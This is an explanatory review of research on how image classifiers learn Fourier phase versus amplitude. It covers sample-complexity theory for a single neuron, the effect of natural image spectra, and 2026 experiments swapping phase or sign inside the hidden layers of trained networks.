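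Suppose, as a simplified case, that a wave of height 1 always has a phase of exactly 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Its value at the first pixel is then 1, 0, −1 or 0. These values average 0 and their squares average 1/2, just as they would for a wave with a random phase. But their fourth powers average 1/2, compared with 3/8 for a random phase. In the full model, too, the classes first differ in products of four pixel values.

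### Why the neuron needs so many examples

The neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Its $N$ weights form a pattern of their own, which training keeps at length 1. To solve the task, this pattern has to come to resemble the altered wave. Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be the overlaps of the weights with a cosine and a sine wave at the right frequency. An overlap is 0 if the patterns are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The neuron's average loss is

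$$L=1-c_1(\alpha_u^4+\alpha_v^4)+c_2\,\alpha_u^2\alpha_v^2+\dots$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The lowest power in this expression is four, counting $\alpha_u^2\alpha_v^2$ as a fourth power. Specialists call this number the information exponent. A difference in pairwise statistics would normally add squared terms and lower the exponent to 2.

A high exponent is a problem because training starts with random weights, whose overlap $\alpha$ with any particular wave is only about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.1 when $N=100$. The slope that guides training is proportional to $\alpha^3$ for an exponent of 4 and to $\alpha$ for an exponent of 2. With $\alpha=0.1$, these factors are 0.001 and 0.1, so the phase signal starts about 100 times weaker than a pairwise signal, while the noise from individual examples is about the same.

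A rough calculation in the paper turns this into a number of examples. With a well-chosen learning rate, the overlap grows per example by about

$$\frac{(\text{slope})^2}{\alpha N}$$

For an exponent of 4 this is $\alpha^5/N$, and growing from $1/\sqrt N$ to a sizeable overlap takes about $N^3$ examples. For an exponent of 2 it is $\alpha/N$, which takes about $N\log N$. These are the numbers for small greyscale images, leaving out constant factors:

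| Pixels | $N\log N$ (pairwise signal) | $N^2$ | $N^3$ (this phase signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (8×8) | 270 | 4,100 | 260,000 |
| 100 (10×10) | 460 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 256 (16×16) | 1,400 | 66,000 | 17 million |
| 1,024 (32×32) | 7,100 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |

CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images.

Ricci and colleagues proved the cubic rule for noise with a flat spectrum, meaning that all waves are equally strong on average. The proof covers online gradient descent, which uses each example once. As $N$ grows, the overlaps shrink to zero if the number of examples is far below $N^3$. The overlaps reach some fixed positive size if the number of examples is far above $N^3\log^2N$ and the learning rate is suitable. The theorem describes how the required number of examples grows with $N$, but doesn't give an exact count for any particular $N$. In simulations with $N=100$, the neuron found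 the wave when the number of examples was proportional to $N^3$, but not when it was proportional to $N$ or $N^2$.

Other methods may need far fewer examples. Bardone and colleagues cite results suggesting that some practical algorithms could find a similar fourth-order signal with about $N^2$ examples. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely and Bardone, 2023) found that neural networks learned a related task from a quadratic number of examples. Methods that train only the last layer on top of random features did no better than guessing with the same amount of data.

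The hidden signal also differs from an edge because it is a single wave that tends to fall at four positions in the frame, so shifting each image by a random amount would normally erase it. An edge depends on several waves lining up, and that alignment survives any shift. Edges can also show up in products of three pixels, which would allow an exponent of 3 and a requirement of about $N^2$. The cubic rule is therefore an exact result about one kind of phase signal, but only a loose guide to how hard edges are to learn.

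### A natural spectrum speeds up learning

The cotton and lace network began to use phase soon after it started to improve, although the cubic rule suggests a long delay between learning amplitude and learning phase. Ricci and colleagues suspected that the natural $1/f$ slope was helping the network learn phase. They checked this with the two training tests described in the first section, which leave only phase to distinguish the fabrics. Networks took much longer to start learning from patches with every amplitude set to 1 than from the originals. Learning was considerably faster when the lace was given the cotton's amplitudes, which preserves the slope, than when the amplitudes were flattened. The same happened with patches of 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels.

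The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, the researchers either flattened the amplitudes or gave every class the amplitudes of the first class. They regrouped ImageNet into ten broad classes, such as dogs, boats and fungi, and either flattened the amplitudes or replaced them with the average. Flattening slowed learning on both datasets, and the network learned faster with a shared natural spectrum than with a flat one. All versions had the same overall contrast, so the flat images were not fainter than the others. The researchers present these results as learning curves and do not quantify the speed-up.

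### How a strong wave reveals its phase

The theory offers an explanation. Let $\lambda$ be the average squared amplitude of the wave that carries the phase signal, on a scale where a flat spectrum has $\lambda=1$. Ricci and colleagues proved that the fourth-power terms in the loss are then multiplied by $\lambda^2$. At the start of training, these terms have a size of about

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{N^2}$$

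With 100 pixels and a flat spectrum, this is 1/10,000. If $\lambda=\sqrt N=10$, it is 1/100, as large as a pairwise signal would be. This increase requires only about tripling the wave's amplitude, because a signal in products of four pixels grows with the fourth power of amplitude. The wave's strength doesn't distinguish the classes, since both have the same spectrum, but it makes the wave's unusual phase easier to detect.

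In a simulation with 300 pixels, six waves were much stronger than the rest, and one of the six carried the phase signal. Four of the other five were stronger than that one, so the neuron could not succeed by picking the strongest wave. After about 100,000 examples, its weights resembled all six strong waves. They then stopped resembling the five useless waves and settled on the right one, within $N^3$ = 27 million examples. The loss did not begin to fall until about a million examples, so it did not show the neuron's early progress.

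The explanation is only partly proved:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With a flat spectrum, the neuron needs about $N^3$ examples | Proved, up to a logarithmic factor |
| A stronger wave multiplies its phase signal by $\lambda^2$ | Proved |
| If no wave is much stronger than the rest, a number of examples proportional to $N$ is too few | Conjectured |
| If the signal is in one of several very strong waves, slightly more than that is enough | Conjectured |
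| A natural spectrum speeds up learning from phase in real images | Observed in experiments |

For the two conjectures, Ricci and colleagues calculated the average direction in which training moves the weights, but not the random fluctuations around it. Simulations support the second conjecture. When only the wave with the signal was strong, a neuron found the signal in images of 600 to 800 pixels with far fewer than $N^2$ examples.

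*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) had shown another way simple statistics can speed up the learning of complex ones. Networks learned faster when the pairwise and higher-order parts of the data varied together, because learning one helped with the other. Bardone and colleagues proved a similar speed-up for a simple diffusion model. The speed-up from a natural spectrum is more surprising because the pairwise statistics are the same in both classes.

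The formula also implies that a strong wave helps only if it carries useful phase information. If the signal is in a weak wave, with $\lambda=0.1$, the fourth-power terms are 100 times smaller than with a flat spectrum. The strong waves in photographs are the broad ones, so networks should learn the phases of large structures before those of fine detail. Ricci and colleagues did not test this prediction. Flattening the spectrum of real photographs also amplifies their weakest waves, whose phases may be mostly sensor noise, and this could explain part of the slowdown.

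### Consequences for testing and training

A conflict test could give different results at different points in training, because a network may follow amplitude early on and give phase more weight later. But Ricci and colleagues ran their swap test only on the fabrics, and used ResNet-18 only to compare learning speeds. Repeating the swap test on a ResNet-18 at intervals during training would show whether large networks go through the same stages.

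If networks do learn amplitude before phase, the amplitude stage may be short. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, found that a convolutional network does most of its learning about overall shape in the first few epochs. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared how quickly networks learn to sort the same ambiguous images by shape or by texture, and concluded that they can learn shape as easily as texture. Shape and texture correspond only loosely to phase and amplitude, but these results make it unlikely that a fully trained network depends on amplitude because training was too short for it to learn phase. Fully trained classifiers do use phase, since their accuracy drops to about 2% when Yıldırım randomises the phases inside them.

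The results also matter for training networks to rely less on amplitude. Setting every amplitude to 1 makes amplitude useless as a clue, but it also removes the slope that helps networks learn from phase. Wadia and Duckworth (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, had already found that a related step, whitening a whole dataset, can reduce or even prevent generalisation to new examples. Swapping amplitudes between images, as APR does, makes them equally useless as a clue but keeps the natural slope. This may partly explain why, in Tan and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a network trained on recombined images classified ordinary photographs more accurately than one trained on phase-only images.

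## 2026: swapping phase inside trained networks

Swapping phase between images at the pixel level tests a whole network at once and shows little about the steps between image and answer. Yıldırım applied Oppenheim and Lim's 1981 swap in the hidden layers of trained classifiers. After swaps in the last layers, 75% to 91% of answers, depending on the network, matched the image that supplied the phase or the network's closest equivalent to phase.

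### The swap in a hidden layer

A hidden layer turns an image into a large grid of numbers, one for each position and each feature channel. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the grids for images A and B. Each number is the product of a magnitude $|h|$, which is its size, and a phase-like part $\phi(h)$. The swap keeps the magnitudes of one image and takes the phase-like parts of the other:

$$\tilde h_A=|h_A|\,\phi(h_B),\qquad \tilde h_B=|h_B|\,\phi(h_A)$$

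The network then finishes its calculation from the altered grid. What $\phi$ means depends on the network:

- **Complex angle.** If the hidden values are complex numbers, $\phi(h)=h/|h|$, which keeps the angle and discards the length.
- **Spatial Fourier phase.** If they are real numbers laid out like a picture, Yıldırım Fourier-transforms each channel, swaps the phases and transforms back. This is the 1981 experiment on a feature map instead of a photograph.
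- **Sign.** A single real number is either positive or negative, which amounts to a phase of 0° or 180°. Here $\phi(h)$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

The study covers four networks. PRISM2D calculates with complex numbers, and GFNet uses real numbers but filters them in the Fourier domain. Yıldırım trained both from scratch on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were pretrained on all 1,000 classes, but their predictions were restricted to the same 100.

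The test images formed 2,488 pairs from different classes. Each pair gave two altered grids, so each swap had 4,976 trials. An answer could match the class of the phase donor, of the magnitude donor, or of neither, and guessing would match a given donor 1% of the time.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary images | Answers matching the phase or sign donor, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | about 93% | 91% |
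| ResNet-50 | 25 million | about 93% | 88% |
| PRISM2D | 7 million | about 78% | 76% |
| GFNet | 7 million | about 78% | 75% |

These rates are close to the highest one could expect, because even replacing A's entire grid with B's would make the network name B's class only about as often as it classifies ordinary images correctly. Swapping only the phase or sign therefore had about 95 to 98% of the effect of swapping everything.

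The networks reached this point at different depths. ViT-B/16 already followed the sign donor after a swap in its first block, and PRISM2D reached about 76% by layer 2. GFNet rose more gradually, and ResNet-50 stayed near the minimum until its last few blocks.

### Why the sign donor has an advantage

Part of this result follows from geometry. Suppose two images produce the hidden values $a=(2,-2,1,-1)$ and $b=(1,2,-1,-2)$. Giving $a$ the signs of $b$ yields $(2,2,-1,-1)$. How closely two lists match in direction is usually measured by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The altered list has a cosine of 0.9 with $b$ and 0 with $a$, although all its magnitudes came from $a$.

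Yıldırım proves that the cosine between the altered grid and the phase donor's grid always equals the cosine between the two sets of magnitudes:

$$\cos(\tilde h_A,h_B)=\cos(|h_A|,|h_B|)$$

Magnitudes are never negative, so this tends to be large even for unrelated images. For long lists of independent, normally distributed random numbers, it would be about 0.64 ($2/\pi$) if the numbers are real and about 0.79 ($\pi/4$) if they are complex. The measured values were 0.7 to 0.8.

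Yıldırım accepts that the cosine is inflated and relies on the networks' answers instead. But those answers also depend on the geometry, because the networks end with a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the final features. A grid that points mostly in B's direction will usually get B's answer. If A's and B's signs agree no more often than chance, the altered grid keeps almost none of A's direction. A late sign swap should therefore favour the sign donor in almost any network whose hidden values spread evenly around zero. This makes the agreement among such different designs less surprising, though geometry alone doesn't explain why they reach it at different depths.

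### ResNet-50 and its hidden signs

ResNet-50 at first looked like an exception, because swapping signs between its blocks did almost nothing. But each block ends with a ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero, so there are no signs left to swap.

Yıldırım therefore made the swap just before the ReLU. Suppose three hidden values at that point are $(3,-2,1)$ for image A and $(-1,4,2)$ for image B:

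1. Without a swap, the ReLU turns A's values into $(3,0,1)$ and B's into $(0,4,2)$.
2. Swapping signs after the ReLU leaves A's values at $(3,0,1)$, because everything counts as positive.
3. Swapping signs before the ReLU first gives $(-3,2,1)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0,2,1)$.

The last result combines A's activation strengths with B's set of active units. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a network with ReLUs, the sign records which units are active. With the swap at this position in ResNet-50's late blocks, the predicted class matched the sign donor in up to 88% of cases. The class depends largely on which feature detectors respond, and much less on how strongly each one responds.

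After its last block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions and passes only these averages to the classifier. A channel's average depends only on its zero-frequency Fourier coefficient. Just before pooling, swapping only this coefficient made the network name the donor's class 93% of the time, while swapping all the others had no effect. Both outcomes were certain in advance because the classifier receives only the averages. The informative result is that the same zero-frequency swap had no effect before the last few blocks.

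Spatial Fourier phase showed the opposite trend. Swapping it transferred the class about 70% of the time near block 2 and progressively less often in later blocks. ResNet-50 seems to start with the layout of features across the picture and gradually convert it into a list of which features are present. *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) describes the same conversion in convolutional classifiers generally, whose spatial grids shrink with depth while the number of channels grows.

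Yıldırım concludes that all four networks end with a code based on phase or sign. For ResNet-50, this depends on the definition. Its classifier receives channel averages taken after a ReLU, so they are never negative. Like a photograph's average brightness, they therefore always have a Fourier phase of zero, and the classifier receives only amplitude.

### The controls

Yıldırım found that the correlation between different images' magnitudes rose with depth but stayed near 0.6. If magnitudes in late layers had been nearly the same for every image, the altered grid would have been almost a copy of the phase donor's, and the swaps would have proved little.

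Randomising the phases throughout a network cut accuracy to about 2%. This is a removal test, so some of the drop may come from giving later layers input unlike anything in training.

In the average-magnitude test, each image kept its own phases or signs but received the average magnitudes of its batch. PRISM2D and GFNet stayed close to their usual 78%, and ViT-B/16 stayed above 90%. These networks can do without an image's own magnitudes.

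The networks still seem to need magnitudes in a typical pattern, since setting every magnitude to 1 also reduced accuracy to chance. Yıldırım lists this among the ways of destroying phase, but it leaves every phase intact. The control that substitutes average magnitudes is also much milder than the one that substitutes random phases. Hsiao, Ip and Millane raised a similar objection to the classic phase swap between photographs.

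Replacing the magnitudes with averages reduced ResNet-50's accuracy almost to chance. This too follows from the ReLU, which leaves no negative signs. With the magnitudes also averaged, every image in the batch ends up with the same grid, and no classifier could tell them apart. Averaging before the ReLU would be a fairer test, since each image would keep its own pattern of active units.

Göring and colleagues came closer to that test. They replaced every hidden magnitude in a ResNet-18 with a random number but kept the signs, counting units that the ReLU had switched off as negative. The network still classified 93 to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with any of four activation functions. When they flipped 20% of the signs instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, chance level.

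Their comparison also favours signs, because they restored the original signs at every later layer after randomising magnitudes but let the damage from flipped signs spread. Fully connected networks were also less tolerant of random magnitudes. Their accuracy on house-number images fell by 32 to 36 points with three of the four activation functions, including ReLU, and by about 2 points with the other.

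**A replaced donor.** Yıldırım also kept A's magnitudes and exchanged the phase donor B for a third image, C:

| Network and layer | Names B, with B's phase | Names B, with C's phase | Names C, with C's phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D, layer 2 | 72.2% | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| PRISM2D, layer 9 | 75.9% | 2.7% | 84.3% |
| GFNet, layer 11 | 74.7% | 12.0% | 74.5% |

The answer moved to the new donor, as it should if the donor's phase determines it. Oddly, PRISM2D named C more often than it classifies ordinary images correctly, so the replacement images may have been easier than average. GFNet still named B 12% of the time, although nothing from B remained in the grid.

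### The same swap in the pixels

When Yıldırım swapped the Fourier phases of the photographs themselves, PRISM2D and GFNet predicted the phase donor's class about 14% of the time, about a fifth of the rate for swaps inside the networks.

The other 86% of answers determine whether Chen and colleagues' 2021 claim holds for these two networks. It would hold if most of those answers matched the amplitude donor. If most matched neither donor, the networks were simply failing to recognise the pictures. Yıldırım gives no figures for this split and no pixel results for ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16.

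Other studies fill most of the gap. In 2022, Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, and both models' predictions matched the amplitude donor in well under 1% of cases. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) showed the same kind of picture to vision-language models and asked them to choose the best description from a list of 16 objects.

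| Tested by | Network | Phase donor | Amplitude donor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Yıldırım | PRISM2D and GFNet | about 14% | not reported | not reported |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B | 33.9% | 0.3% | 65.8% |
| Gavrikov and colleagues | Four vision-language models, average | 95.6% | 0.3% | 4.1% |

Wherever anyone has counted, answers matching the amplitude donor are rare. What varies is how often a network recognises the phase donor.

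Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, found a similar spread in more than 150 networks. They measured how often a network gave a recombined image the same label as the image that supplied its phase. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs matched the phase image more often, and transformers tended to do better than convolutional networks. The best reached only about half of human performance. They did not count matches with the image that supplied the amplitude, or explain how they obtained the human figure.

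The vision-language models have no such deficit. Among answers that named either donor, every model chose the phase donor at least 98.7% of the time, and people did so 97.4% of the time. Much of the difference from ResNet-50 may come from the test, which offered 16 classes where ResNet-50 had 1,000. The photographs also showed single, centred objects. Gavrikov and colleagues stretched each colour channel to the full brightness range after the swap, so the amplitude donor no longer set the picture's average colour.

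They then tried to make the models report the amplitude donor. Prompts optimised for this purpose raised such answers only from 0.3% to 2.2%, while answers that matched neither donor rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. Next they trained extra input vectors and added them to the image patches to steer two of the models towards the amplitude donor. The same method steered the models almost perfectly between the foreground and background objects of a picture, but at most 0.8% of the answers that named a donor named the amplitude donor. These models apparently can't identify an object from its amplitude spectrum, even when their instructions or the added vectors favour it.

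### From hidden signs back to the image

A network's reliance on hidden phase or sign does not show whether it relies on the phase of the image. For example, a network could measure the total amplitude of an image's fine detail, subtract a threshold, and output "frog" if the result is positive and "bird" if it is negative. Scrambling the image's phases would never change the output, except through any clipping of the pixels. But swapping the sign of that result, the network's only hidden value, between a frog image and a bird image would change the output every time, so the network would score 100% for following the sign donor.

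The reverse can happen too. A network could find edges from how an image's waves align, then record the count as a positive number in a hidden layer. The predicted class would then depend on phase in the image and on magnitude in the hidden layer.

A late swap also takes place after the network has processed both intact photographs. By then the phase donor's grid already reflects most of the processing needed to recognise it, whichever features of the photograph the network used. This is probably one reason why swaps succeed so much more often in hidden layers than in pixels. Yıldırım infers from the difference that the networks build their phase code instead of inheriting it from the pixels. That is plausible, but if so, the code is poor evidence about what the networks take from the pixels.

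ResNet-50's 70% near block 2 comes closest to testing the image itself, since early feature maps still follow the picture's layout. But phase in a feature map means something different from phase in the image. After a ReLU, a feature map shows where in the picture a certain pattern of stripes is strong. The map's phases record the positions of the strong places, but the strength at each place is a local amplitude of the original image. A network could therefore discard all the phases within small regions of the image and still depend heavily on the spatial phase of its feature maps. Morgan, Ross and Hayes found the same ambiguity when they cut pictures into patches.

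Guth and colleagues built networks from wavelets, short waves confined to a small region, each with its own strength and phase. Networks that discarded the phases and kept the strengths could match a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, while networks that kept the phases and only reduced the strengths did significantly worse. Discarding local phase at each layer is therefore compatible with good recognition, as long as the grid preserves the positions, and convolutional networks may work roughly this way.

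The choice of networks also limits the comparison. PRISM2D adapts a language model that Yıldırım and Yücedağ designed to favour phase information over magnitude information (*Language as a Wave Phenomenon*, 2025), so it is not a neutral example. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were trained on ten times as many classes as the other two networks, so differences between the pairs may come from training data instead of design. Comparisons across depth within a single network do not have this problem.

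Yıldırım also suggests that the results explain why convolutional networks favour texture more than transformers do, but concedes that the link is only a loose analogy where "phase" means sign. The study does not test the networks on common corruptions, adversarial attacks or images whose shape and texture conflict, so it does not show whether a network with a stronger sign code is more robust.

A further experiment could connect the hidden code to the image by swapping phases between two photographs before running the recombined picture through the network. Its hidden signs at each layer could then be compared with those of the two intact photographs. If they matched the signs of the photograph that supplied the phase in early layers but stopped matching later, the comparison would show where ResNet-50 loses an object that people can still see.
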